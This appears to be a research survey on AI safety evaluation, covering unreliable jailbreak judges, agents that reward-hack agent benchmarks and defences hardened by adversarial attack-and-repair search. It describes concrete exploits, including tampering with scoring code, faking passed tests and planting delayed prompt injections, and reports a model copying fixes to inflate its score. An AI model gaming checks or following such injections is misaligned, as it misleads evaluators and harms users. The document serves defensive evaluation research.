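Most evaluations count a behaviour as broken as soon as the judge flags one output. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each behaviour instead. If each flagged output has a 50% chance of being harmful, three of them give an 87.5% chance that at least one is. If the chance is only 20%, it takes 11 flagged outputs to pass 90%. These figures assume independent errors, but a judge may repeat the same error across outputs for one behaviour. The attack also has to keep running after its first apparent success, which takes more computation.

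They also offer ReliableBench, a set of the 41 behaviours from their 100 that judges assess most accurately. Restricting the test to these raises judges' average accuracy on disputed outputs to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). The researchers chose the behaviours using the same labels they used to measure the improvement, so part of it may be chance. The larger problem is that ReliableBench leaves out behaviours that judges find difficult to assess, so a model that readily helps with those kinds of harm could still do well on it.

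Their second dataset, JudgeStressTest, tests judges on 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. These outputs tend to be hard for other judges too. When three of the judges were wrong about an output, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. A good score on this set would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how a judge handles a new attack that exploits different mistakes.

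A better judging method can reduce errors without dropping any behaviours. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. When Mu ran JADES and the JailbreakBench method on the same underlying model, JADES wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed attacks in the second dataset as successful, and its overall accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than the JailbreakBench method's. JADES is more elaborate than asking for a single verdict, and Mu didn't test it against a search that optimises for its score.

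Human checks are the most direct remedy. Beyer and colleagues suggest reading about 100 outputs for each new attack or defence, which is manageable but gives only a rough estimate. If 50 of 100 flagged outputs are harmful, the precision could plausibly be between 40% and 60%, which puts the corrected ASR of attack A between 24% and 36%. For attack B, 80 harmful outputs out of 100 would give a corrected ASR between 32% and 39%. These ranges overlap, so 100 checks per attack wouldn't show which is stronger. Finding missed successes also requires reading outputs that the judge didn't flag, and when successes are rare, few of those will be harmful.

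Judging is easier when success means that an agent has done something observable. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) had people compare a judge's verdicts with records of what agents had done, and the two agreed in 98% of the audited cases. In every error, the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. The judge had counted half of the audited cases as successes, so about 96% of those were real, and correcting for the errors would change the success rate only slightly. This approach doesn't work for harmful advice, which has no effect to observe, and programs that check for an effect can also have flaws.

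## Can an agent pass a benchmark without doing the task?

An agent can pass most of the popular agent benchmarks that researchers audited in 2026 without doing the task. These benchmarks mostly measure capability, such as fixing bugs or navigating websites, and an agent can often earn full marks by exploiting flaws in the scoring code, which runs the tests and awards marks. Automated searches find many of these flaws and can repair some. But the repairs protect much less against an attacker who can read the scoring code, and some repairs cause honest work to be rejected.

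The kinds of flaw found in these audits carry over to safety benchmarks, because many safety tests, such as AgentDojo, also run an agent in a simulated environment and use code to check what it did. The failure rates don't carry over. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) describes another such test, AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks and scores its safety as one minus the average share of the grading criteria it met. If the agent does the harm in a way that the criteria don't cover, its safety score goes up. An agent that can write to the files a scorer reads could also record a good safety result for itself, just as it could on a coding test.

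### An automated audit of ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. The agent first reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the scoring code handles something that a tested model controls. It then checks for eight classes of flaw, partly by running programs that search code for risky patterns. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs the benchmark to measure the exploit's score.

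The exploit must start the benchmark the official way, without changing the benchmark's code beforehand, and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. Otherwise BenchJack could rewrite the scoring code, which wouldn't show what a tested model could do.

Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from past cases of reward hacking and turned them into a list of checks for designers, the Agent-Eval Checklist.

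| Class of flaw | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scoring code share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests where the agent's code also runs |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena keeps 5,000 questions and answers in a public repository |
| The scoring code executes text from the agent | AgentBench can run an agent's answer to a database task as a program |
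| A judge model reads the agent's text as instructions | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking it off |
| Text matching is too loose | WebArena accepts some long answers that merely contain the right one |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench doesn't count a crash during scoring as a failure |
| The scoring code accepts results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can edit |
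| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | AgentBench gives one of its containers control over the host's other containers |

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, has such a flaw. The agent receives a description of a bug in real software and submits a change to the code. The benchmark applies the change and runs the tests in the same container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. It restores the original test files first but leaves any new files the agent added. One new nine-line file can make the test program report every test as passed, and the benchmark accepts that report.

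BenchJack found 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit worked on fewer than 90% of tasks. In six of the ten, the main flaw was a shared environment, a result that the agent could have written, or both. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score. When a benchmark is expensive to run, BenchJack may try its exploit on only a sample of tasks.

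These scores show what an agent could do, but a model taking the test normally may never try it. Some models do take shortcuts in normal testing. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied the fix from the software's recorded history for roughly a quarter of its correct answers. To measure how often models take such shortcuts, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two in each task, a hidden solution and readable tests, and records whether the agent uses them.

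### The hacker–fixer loop

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) begins with an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works through a computer's command line. The researchers told three frontier models to pass the tests without doing the work. The models couldn't see the scoring code. A judge model then separated exploits from legitimate solutions, and the researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with exploits and found no false positives. In all, 323 tasks (16%) were exploitable.

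Many of the exploits were simple. One task asked for a program that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports which are failing. The test files had names such as "healthy_ssd", so an agent wrote a program that ignored the data and based its report on the file name. Another task asked the agent to identify suspicious network requests by capturing traffic. The agent copied the addresses from the application's source code instead, and the scoring code checked only the addresses.

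The 16% figure depends on how researchers count exploitable tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier description of the dataset, lists 331. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, gives 409 of 1,860, or 22%. All three sources report the same 3,632 successful exploits. The latest two counts agree on one benchmark, SETA, with 238 tasks, so they differ because of the Terminal Bench family, whose versions overlap. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47.

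The audit also found tasks with several unrelated exploits, so blocking one would leave the others open. Zhong and colleagues therefore repair tasks in a loop with three agents:

1. **Attack.** An attacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts per round and sees why the earlier ones failed. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. **Repair.** A repairer reads the record of the successful exploit and edits the scoring code or the task's environment to block it.
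3. **Check.** A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and the repairer tries again with the record of the failure.

The next attack targets the repaired task, and the loop runs for up to ten rounds. Before the loop starts, the solver gets four attempts at the original task, and the researchers exclude any task it can't solve.

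They ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash as attacker and repairer, then tested the repaired tasks with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test it received descriptions of exploits that other people had published, and in the other it had to find its own. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of tasks.

On KernelBench, where an agent must write fast programs for graphics processors, the attack success rate (ASR) with known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. The unaided ASR fell from 76% to 0% for the stronger model and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers general command-line work, the ASR with known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and the unaided ASR fell from 39% to 17%. About a tenth of the passing attacks on Terminal Bench were actually honest solutions. Excluding these, the unaided ASR fell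 from 31.5% to 12.7%.

### How a weaker model can protect against a stronger one

The loop's attacker is weaker than the model in the final test. To compensate, the loop lets the attacker read the scoring code, which the stronger model can't do, and benefit from repairs made on other tasks.

Reading the code lets a weak attacker target particular checks instead of guessing. KernelBench's score is a speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission, so an attacker can raise the score by slowing down the reference. On one task, attackers in the loop exploited this twice, and one reported a speedup of more than 93,000 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this exploit, although it doesn't require seeing the code. Repairing such a flaw also stops attackers who might have found it without reading the code.

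Sharing fixes keeps the loop from solving the same problem many times. All of KernelBench's tasks measure speed the same way, so an exploit that tampers with the clock works on all of them. Repairers send general fixes to a common store, and the loop adds them to the other tasks. The final scoring code for KernelBench's first task contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself.

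Zhong and colleagues tested each advantage separately. In the table, "known" means the stronger attacker had a description of a published exploit. The starting rates for Terminal Bench combine three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Attacker in the loop reads the code | Repairs shared | KernelBench, known | KernelBench, unaided | Terminal Bench, known | Terminal Bench, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
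| No loop | No loop | 62% | 76% | 51.6% | 42.3% |
| No | No | 52% | 20% | | |
| No | Yes | 6% | 0% | 56.2% | 22.3% |
| Yes | No | 2% | 0% | 45.9% | 24.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% | 39.5% | 16.9% |

On KernelBench, either advantage alone was nearly enough. On Terminal Bench, known exploits worked slightly more often after a loop whose attacker couldn't read the code. That attacker had never tried exploits of this kind, so the repairs didn't block them, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the added code gave these exploits more code to target.

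The zeros on KernelBench come from static attacks. The researchers collected the attackers' submissions once and rescored them after each round of repairs. They argue that an attacker that sees neither the scoring code nor its output would submit the same thing every time. That is reasonable for a single blind attempt, but an attacker that learns from its scores, as a model does during training, could adapt to the repairs.

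### Why some benchmarks resist repair

KernelBench improved more partly because its tasks differ only in the program to be written and share all their scoring code, so every repair helped every task. Terminal Bench's tasks each have their own tests, and Bercovich and colleagues point out that the exploits in their dataset are specific to each task and so harder to patch.

That doesn't explain why the known exploits still worked so often on Terminal Bench, because those exploits aren't specific to a task. All eight tamper with programs or files that the scoring depends on, such as the program that runs the tests. They work because the tests run in a container that the agent has just controlled. The most successful exploit worked 87% of the time before the repairs and 73% afterwards. A repairer can add checks to the tests, but the agent may already have replaced the tools that run those checks.

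When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the ten benchmarks, nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when they ran it on the patched versions. The patches had reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues conclude that some flaws, such as running the agent and the scoring code in the same process, are design choices that a patch can't undo.

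Three rounds of auditing and patching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues describe these four benchmarks, which had responded best to the first patch, as free of fatal design flaws. But they identified them by that response, so the result is a poor guide to how a new benchmark would respond. BenchJack also both guided and tested the repairs, so another attacker might still find exploits.

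Zeng and colleagues' system first moves the scoring code into a separate container that the agent never touches and copies across only the files the task asked for. It then makes repairs using a version of the hacker–fixer loop, which can also narrow the list of copied files. The table shows the results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks after repairs by a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Claude Opus 5 made both the honest attempts and the attacks.

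| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Unaided ASR | ASR with known exploits | ASR when the attacker reads the scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate scoring | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate scoring and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most of the known exploits, which the earlier loop had barely reduced. It did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the scoring code and so see which wrong answers it accepts. The repairs made these attacks less successful, but nearly two thirds still succeeded after 15 rounds. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's unaided attack success rate fell from 93% to 0%, but its rate was still 81% when it could read the code.

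An agent normally can't see the scoring code while it takes a test, so the unaided rate is closer to ordinary use. But many benchmarks publish their code, and a model could have learned it in training or could find it online during a test. For public benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, the figures for attackers who read the code are the more cautious guide.

Repeated attacks were worth the extra computation. Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, using the same checks on honest solutions. Attackers who read the code had an ASR of 83% after the single repair and 63% after the loop. Some weaknesses could be found only by attacking the repaired version. On one task, the repairer first stopped the agent from replacing the tests. The attacker then disabled a comparison function that the tests relied on, and after the next repair it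 disabled the new function too.

### Repairs that reject honest solutions

A repairer can block every exploit by making the scoring code reject everything. Something close to this happened on KernelBench, where Zhong and colleagues saved money by checking repairs with a fixed reference solution instead of a model that solves the task afresh. The reference solution didn't use the standard method for submitting custom programs, so nobody noticed when the repairs blocked that method. The loop's final version rejected every honest solution along with every exploit.

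The researchers fixed this afterwards by showing the repairer an honest solution that failed and asking for the smallest change that would let it pass. Honest pass rates returned to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Opus 4.7, and the attacks still failed. The 0% attack success rate on KernelBench is therefore valid, but the benchmark became usable only after this extra repair outside the loop.

On Terminal Bench, a model served as the solver throughout, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. One successful attempt by a solver shows that a task is still possible, but other reasonable approaches may no longer pass. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the repairer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test blocked agents that faked the result, but it also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly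 different formula.

Zeng and colleagues check each benchmark repair in three ways. A model reviews the repair for changes to what the task requires, the system replays a collection of known honest solutions, and a solver then attempts the task without help. In one case, a repair passed all 11 replays but left out a file that a new honest solution needed, and the solver's attempt exposed the problem. After the repairs, honest attempts by Opus 5 passed 91.2% of the time with all three checks, compared with 71.2% without any. However, attackers who read the code also succeeded more often with the checks, at 63.1% compared with 57.5%.

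Some tasks have flaws that changes to the scoring code cannot fix. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Safety tests can have the same problem when a safe action and an unsafe one leave identical traces.

### Wrong solutions that pass without any cheating

A scorer can also give full marks to an agent that tried honestly and failed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates such errors from exploits and gives the example of scoring code that credits an empty file.

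*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. Its system first finds the parts of the software that a correct fix affects and writes tests for any that the existing tests miss. It then has a model write plausible but wrong fixes that pass the tests, and adds tests that reject them. In one task, the original tests covered only passwords stored as text. The new tests also covered numbers, and 25 previously accepted fixes failed.

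The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 fixes that had passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The average drop in score was similar on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, where agents score much lower, so a harder benchmark can have equally weak tests.

New tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests required details of the reference fix that a valid alternative might lack. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. If they had dropped the 53 tasks instead, the tests would have rejected about 15% of the fixes.

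*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows that an audit can mislead if nobody runs the repairs. Of 105 model-written repair tests that gave a clear result, 62% failed on the correct fix. In one set of eight exploitable tasks, a judge model declared seven repaired, but running the new tests against the exploits confirmed only one.

Rajan's estimate of how many tasks were exploitable also depended on which model attacked them. On the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%. Both models had seen part of the correct fix so they could avoid reproducing it. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32%, and 31% of the fixes it offered as exploits were the correct fix.

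Estimates of how many accepted solutions are wrong disagree even more. *TestJack* (2026) writes new tests for each submission that passed and found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five coding benchmarks broke a requirement of the task. Rajan reports that TestJack's rate on one of the five, DeepSWE, was 43.5%, but Rajan's own audit of DeepSWE confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 (0.9%). The two audits covered different models and runs, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a wrong solution. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 solutions (about 40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, but Rajan counted a solution as wrong only if three model reviews agreed, and calls the result a lower bound. The true rate on DeepSWE could lie anywhere between the two audits' rates.

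Other audits cover a wider range of faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 168 benchmarks and reports critical problems, such as ambiguous instructions and wrong answers, in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing those tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench 2 by nearly ten percent. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, which looks mainly for benchmarks that reject valid work. The developers of ScienceAgentBench confirmed 12 of the problems BenchGuard found, including some that made tasks impossible. Auditing 50 biology tasks with it cost less than $15.

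Benchmarks still need these searches after people have carefully repaired them. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacker then found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results, was much harder to exploit, and an agent told to cheat failed on all 61 tasks it finished. But when Rajan deliberately corrupted correct results from 40 of the tasks, five of the graders accepted clearly wrong results. The attacks had not found the flaws in these five graders.

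## Can the same search build better defences?

An automated search can improve a defence much as it repairs scoring code, by alternating attacks and repairs. Defences built this way usually withstand new attacks better than defences trained on a fixed list. But the lowest attack success rates come from tests against attackers closely related to those used in the search, and an unrelated attacker can succeed much more often.

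### The two-sided problem

A defender wants the defence whose worst case is least bad. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of defences the defender could build and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks an attacker could find, the problem is

$$\min_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathrm{ASR}(a,d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(d)\ge u_{\min}$$

Here $U(d)$ is the utility of a system with defence $d$, and $u_{\min}$ is the lowest utility the defender will accept. For each candidate defence, the inner part finds the attack with the highest attack success rate (ASR). The outer part picks the defence for which this highest rate is lowest. This is called a minimax problem. An invented example has three defences and two attacks:

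| Defence | ASR of attack 1 | ASR of attack 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2% | 60% | 80% |
| Limits on tool calls | 15% | 20% | 75% |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a utility floor of 70%, the limits on tool calls are the best choice, because neither attack succeeds against them more than 20% of the time. A defender who tried only attack 1 would choose the filter. Without the floor, a defence that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

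Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a real system, because there are far too many possible attacks. A search gives only a lower bound on it.

The utility floor matters because breaking a system is often the easiest way to secure it. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents find and patch ten known vulnerabilities in a web application for pharmacies. When the attacking and repairing agents worked as a cooperative team, up to 60% of cases ended with a patch that stopped the attack only by breaking the service. When the agents took turns, with a new attack on each patched version, no patch broke the service, and after five rounds the repairer had properly fixed 90% of the vulnerabilities. Huang and colleagues credit the attacker's precise reports, which showed the repairer what to change. However, the test was small, with only ten vulnerabilities in one application. Zhong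 and colleagues' loop for repairing scoring code had a similar problem when its repairs blocked every honest solution.

### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

Training on a fixed list of attacks leaves out the inner maximisation, which is the search for the strongest attack on the current version of the defence. The defence only has to beat the attacks on the list, and Nasr and colleagues showed that new attacks then get through easily. Running a search inside the training loop adds the missing step, so the attacks change as the defence improves.

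In their other experiment, Huang and colleagues used the same turn-taking to improve a guardrail, a set of written rules that screens requests to a chatbot. After four rounds, the guardrail blocked 45% of the attacker's newest jailbreaks, up from none, and a successful attack took about 11 turns instead of 1.5. On fixed prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, the original guardrail already blocked 96%, and the improved one blocked 99%. Testing only on those prompts would have missed both the original weakness and the large one that remained.

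*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on a small model that uses tools. The attacker can plant several injections during one task and revise the later ones after seeing what the agent did. In training, the agent earns 1 point for finishing the user's task safely, loses 0.2 for staying safe without finishing (so it can't avoid a penalty by refusing everything), and loses 1 if the attack succeeds.

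| Training | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks | Tasks finished safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against an attacker that also learns | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by demonstrations | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The second and third versions perform almost equally well against fixed attacks and differ clearly only against adaptive ones. The largest gain came from the demonstrations, in which two stronger models worked through tasks while the trained attackers targeted them. The agent learned to imitate the runs that were both safe and successful.

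To check whether the stronger models explained all of this gain, Zhang and colleagues ran a control with the same two teachers and the same amount of data. They found that the search for attacks helped at both stages. The adaptive ASR was 15% when the teachers faced fixed attacks and the agent had no earlier training. Using the trained attackers to challenge the teachers lowered it to 6%, training the agent against a learning attacker beforehand lowered it to 9%, and doing both lowered it to 0.25%.

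However, the defence was less effective on another benchmark, AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote the injections. These succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 37% against the untrained agent. The demonstrations cut the ASR only from 16% to 14%, compared with 26% to 0.2% in the main test. One difference is that CoER's own attackers share the defender's base model, while GPT-5.4 is unrelated to it. The tasks also differ, so the change of attacker may not explain the whole gap.

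### Searching for a safety harness

A defender who can't retrain a model can search for better rules and code to put around it. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for safety harnesses that combine written policies with a program. The policies state what the model should trust, and the program checks tool calls and can rewrite or block them.

The search produces a separate safety harness for each combination of model and type of work, because different models and tasks need different protections. An agent that trades shares needs a record of past transactions, for example, while an agent that manages files needs protection for passwords and other secrets. Strict checks may be essential for a weak model but only hinder one that already resists most attacks.

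Each round of the search has four steps:

1. A designer, which is a coding agent, reads a description of the deployment and the results of earlier attempts, then writes a new safety harness.
2. A critic reads the new policies and code without seeing the test tasks or the designer's reasoning. It looks for the cheapest way around each rule, such as renaming a file or rewording an instruction, and sends weak rules back for revision.
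3. The safety harness goes through staged tests. It first has to load and run, and then it faces 3 tasks, 12 tasks and finally all 30. A candidate that is clearly worse than having no defence drops out early.
4. An analyser sorts the failures by cause, keeping successful attacks separate from legitimate tasks that went wrong, and adds the lessons to the record for the next round.

Li and colleagues tested the results on held-out tasks with five models and three kinds of work: file management, finance, and telecom customer service. In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful. In an indirect attack, the harmful instruction is a prompt injection. The table gives averages over the fifteen deployments.

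| Safety harness | Direct ASR | Indirect ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 40.4% | 83.1% |
| CaMeL | 44.3% | 31.1% | 69.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.3% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| Progent | 14.7% | 6.3% | 56.4% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 12.6% | 7.4% | 79.8% |

Progent stopped about as many attacks as EvoSafeHarness but reduced utility by 27 points, compared with about three for EvoSafeHarness. The comparison favours EvoSafeHarness because Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each deployment but used the same version of each rival in all of them. CaMeL was also designed to stop prompt injections, so its direct ASR is weak evidence of how well it does that.

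Individual results differ widely from the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a direct ASR of only 1.9% without a defence, so a defence could lower it only slightly. DeepSeek V4-Flash carried out 74% of the direct attacks on files, even with the safety harness the search chose for it.

The search ranks candidates by utility minus ASR, which penalises refusals but doesn't guarantee a minimum utility. With no defence, the average score is about 37, from a utility of 83% and a combined ASR of 46%. A safety harness that stopped every attack but let only 40% of legitimate tasks succeed would score 40 and rank higher. A defender who needs a minimum utility should make it a condition of the search.

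### What happens without the critic

In the most informative experiment in *EvoSafeHarness*, Li and colleagues ran the search with and without the critic for one model, Kimi K2.5, in all three kinds of work. The scores are again utility minus ASR.

| Type of work | Search tasks, with critic | Search tasks, without | Held-out tasks, with critic | Held-out tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
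| Telecom | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| Files | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

Without the critic, the chosen safety harnesses scored as well or better on the search tasks but lost an average of 19.5 points on the held-out tasks. The search scores alone would have made the critic look useless or harmful.

In the telecom example, the designer working without the critic wrote a rule that protected personal data only when the agent used one of two named tools. The rule worked on every search task that involved those tools, but a tool with another name could fetch the same data without triggering the check.

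In the file-management search, the designer detected that a rule depended on particular file names and wrote two later versions without this weakness. But these versions used more computation, and the selection rule broke ties in favour of the candidate that used less, so the search returned the weaker version. The selection rule used only scores and the amount of computation, neither of which showed that renaming a file would defeat the defence.

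Li and colleagues ran only one search for each entry in the table, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Name-based rules also can't explain the finance result, because neither finance harness contained any. Still, the held-out score fell in all three cases. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed the critic from their search for attacks.

The critic matters so much here because every candidate faces the same fixed attacks in the search tasks, so the search could easily produce a defence that beats only those. The critic restores part of the inner maximisation by looking for a way around each candidate. In a separate test, an attacker that revised its injections over sixteen attempts per task raised the ASR against one finished safety harness from 10.7% to 17.9%.

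The search also removed rules. Early candidates often blocked one route at a time, such as uploading a secret file or copying it to a hidden folder. Later ones replaced these blocks with a general rule that data from a sensitive file may not leave the places named in the task. This rule also stopped routes that had never come up during the search.

Most of the final safety harnesses check what the agent is about to do rather than trying to recognise malicious text. In one finance case, an injection turned a user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The safety harness didn't detect the injection, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy. An attacker can disguise an injection in many ways, but the attack only succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action.

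### Attackers and defenders that learn in turn

In co-evolution, an attacker and a defender improve in turn, each against recent versions of the other. CoER's training against a learning attacker is one example. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach against injections that take effect slowly. The researchers first rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks so that the agent would make several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the tool the same. The attack success rate rose from 8% to 54% against a filter called TSGuard, and from 6% to 21% against Meta SecAlign.

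CoDeL's attacker looks for such delayed attacks with a tree search. It chooses when to inject, then a method, and finally the exact text. At each node $u$ of the tree, it follows the branch $v$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde{\Lambda}_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

Here $N_u$ and $N_v$ count the attacks tried so far through the node and the branch, and $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ counts the branch's successes. $\tilde{\Lambda}_v$ is the average delay, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the injection and the agent's first step towards the attacker's goal. The first term is larger for branches whose attacks succeed after a long delay. The second is larger for branches the search has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ sets its weight. Suppose one branch succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with an average delay of 0.5, and another in 3 of 10 with a delay of 0.8. Their first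 terms are 0.20 and 0.24, so the search ranks the second branch higher although it succeeds less often.

The defender then trains on the attacks that worked. At each step it earns 2 points for refusing an injection and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. It also earns 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for progress, the share of attacked tasks that the defender finished safely fell from 83% to 49%, and the attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. Rewarding progress therefore made the defender safer as well as more useful.

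Training against a fixed set of attacks, the defender cut the attack success rate from 40% to 4.5% within three rounds and then had little left to learn. On AgentDojo, attacks later succeeded against that defender 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the defender trained against a learning attacker. When the defender was frozen instead and only the attacker kept learning, the attacker's success rate rose from 27% to 66%.

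CoDeL also did well against an attack search it had not trained against. On AutoDojo, it had an ASR of 8.1%, compared with 18.9% for Meta SecAlign, the strongest of the other defences tested. AutoDojo uses AgentDojo's tasks, and CoDeL had trained on AgentDojo, so only the attacks were new.

Co-evolution can fail even while both sides seem to be improving. The attacker may settle on a few successful tricks, as Tava's did, and the defender may forget how to resist older attacks. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, try to prevent both problems in training against jailbreaks. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and reward the attacker for using neglected cells:

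$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(p_{\mathcal{M}\cup\{x\}})-H(p_{\mathcal{M}})}{\max_b\big[H(p_{\mathcal{M}\cup\{x_b\}})-H(p_{\mathcal{M}})\big]}\right)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is a store of past successful attacks, and $p_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the share of them in each cell. The entropy $H$ is highest when the attacks are spread evenly over the grid. The numerator measures how much the new attack $x$ improves the spread, and the denominator is the largest improvement that an attack in any cell $b$ could make. The reward is therefore 1 for an attack in the emptiest cell and 0 for one that makes the spread less even. Without the division, the reward would shrink towards zero as the store grew.

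The defender also trains on attacks from the store to prevent forgetting. If an attack has succeeded $s$ times and failed $f$ times, DACE estimates its chance of success as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. An attack with one success starts at 2/3, and three subsequent failures would lower the estimate to 1/3. The counts shrink each round, so old results matter less as the defender changes. DACE favours dangerous attacks but also retests some with uncertain estimates, so a single lucky refusal doesn't remove an attack from training.

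Yu and colleagues tested the defenders with attack methods that DACE had not used in training. On Llama 3.1 8B, DACE cut TAP's success rate from 46% to 10%, compared with 25% for MAGIC, an earlier co-evolution method. DACE's advantage over MAGIC was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, where TAP succeeded 33% of the time against DACE and 36% against MAGIC. Multi-turn attacks, which DACE's grid doesn't cover, still succeeded on 79% of behaviours on that model, down from 95%.

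The attackers differed more than the defenders. After 300 training steps, DACE's attacker succeeded 68% of the time against four models it had not trained against. MAGIC's attacker succeeded only 14% of the time, less than the 33% of an untrained attacker, because it had become too specialised to be useful as a general test. Late in training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the grid's cells and MAGIC's used 46%, but their entropy was almost the same, so most of DACE's attacks still came from a minority of cells.

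### A laboratory's own account

OpenAI has used this kind of training on released products. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the browser's agent. The attacker tries each injection in a simulator, reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before submitting it. In one case, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

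*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, alongside many defending models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of its production models. The attacker was rewarded for valid attacks, and in prompt injection tasks the defenders were rewarded for resisting attacks and finishing the user's task. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many different defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses.

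In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders that faced a learning attacker became more robust to held-out attacks than defenders that faced a fixed attacker model. This was true even when the fixed model could query the defender and revise its attacks.

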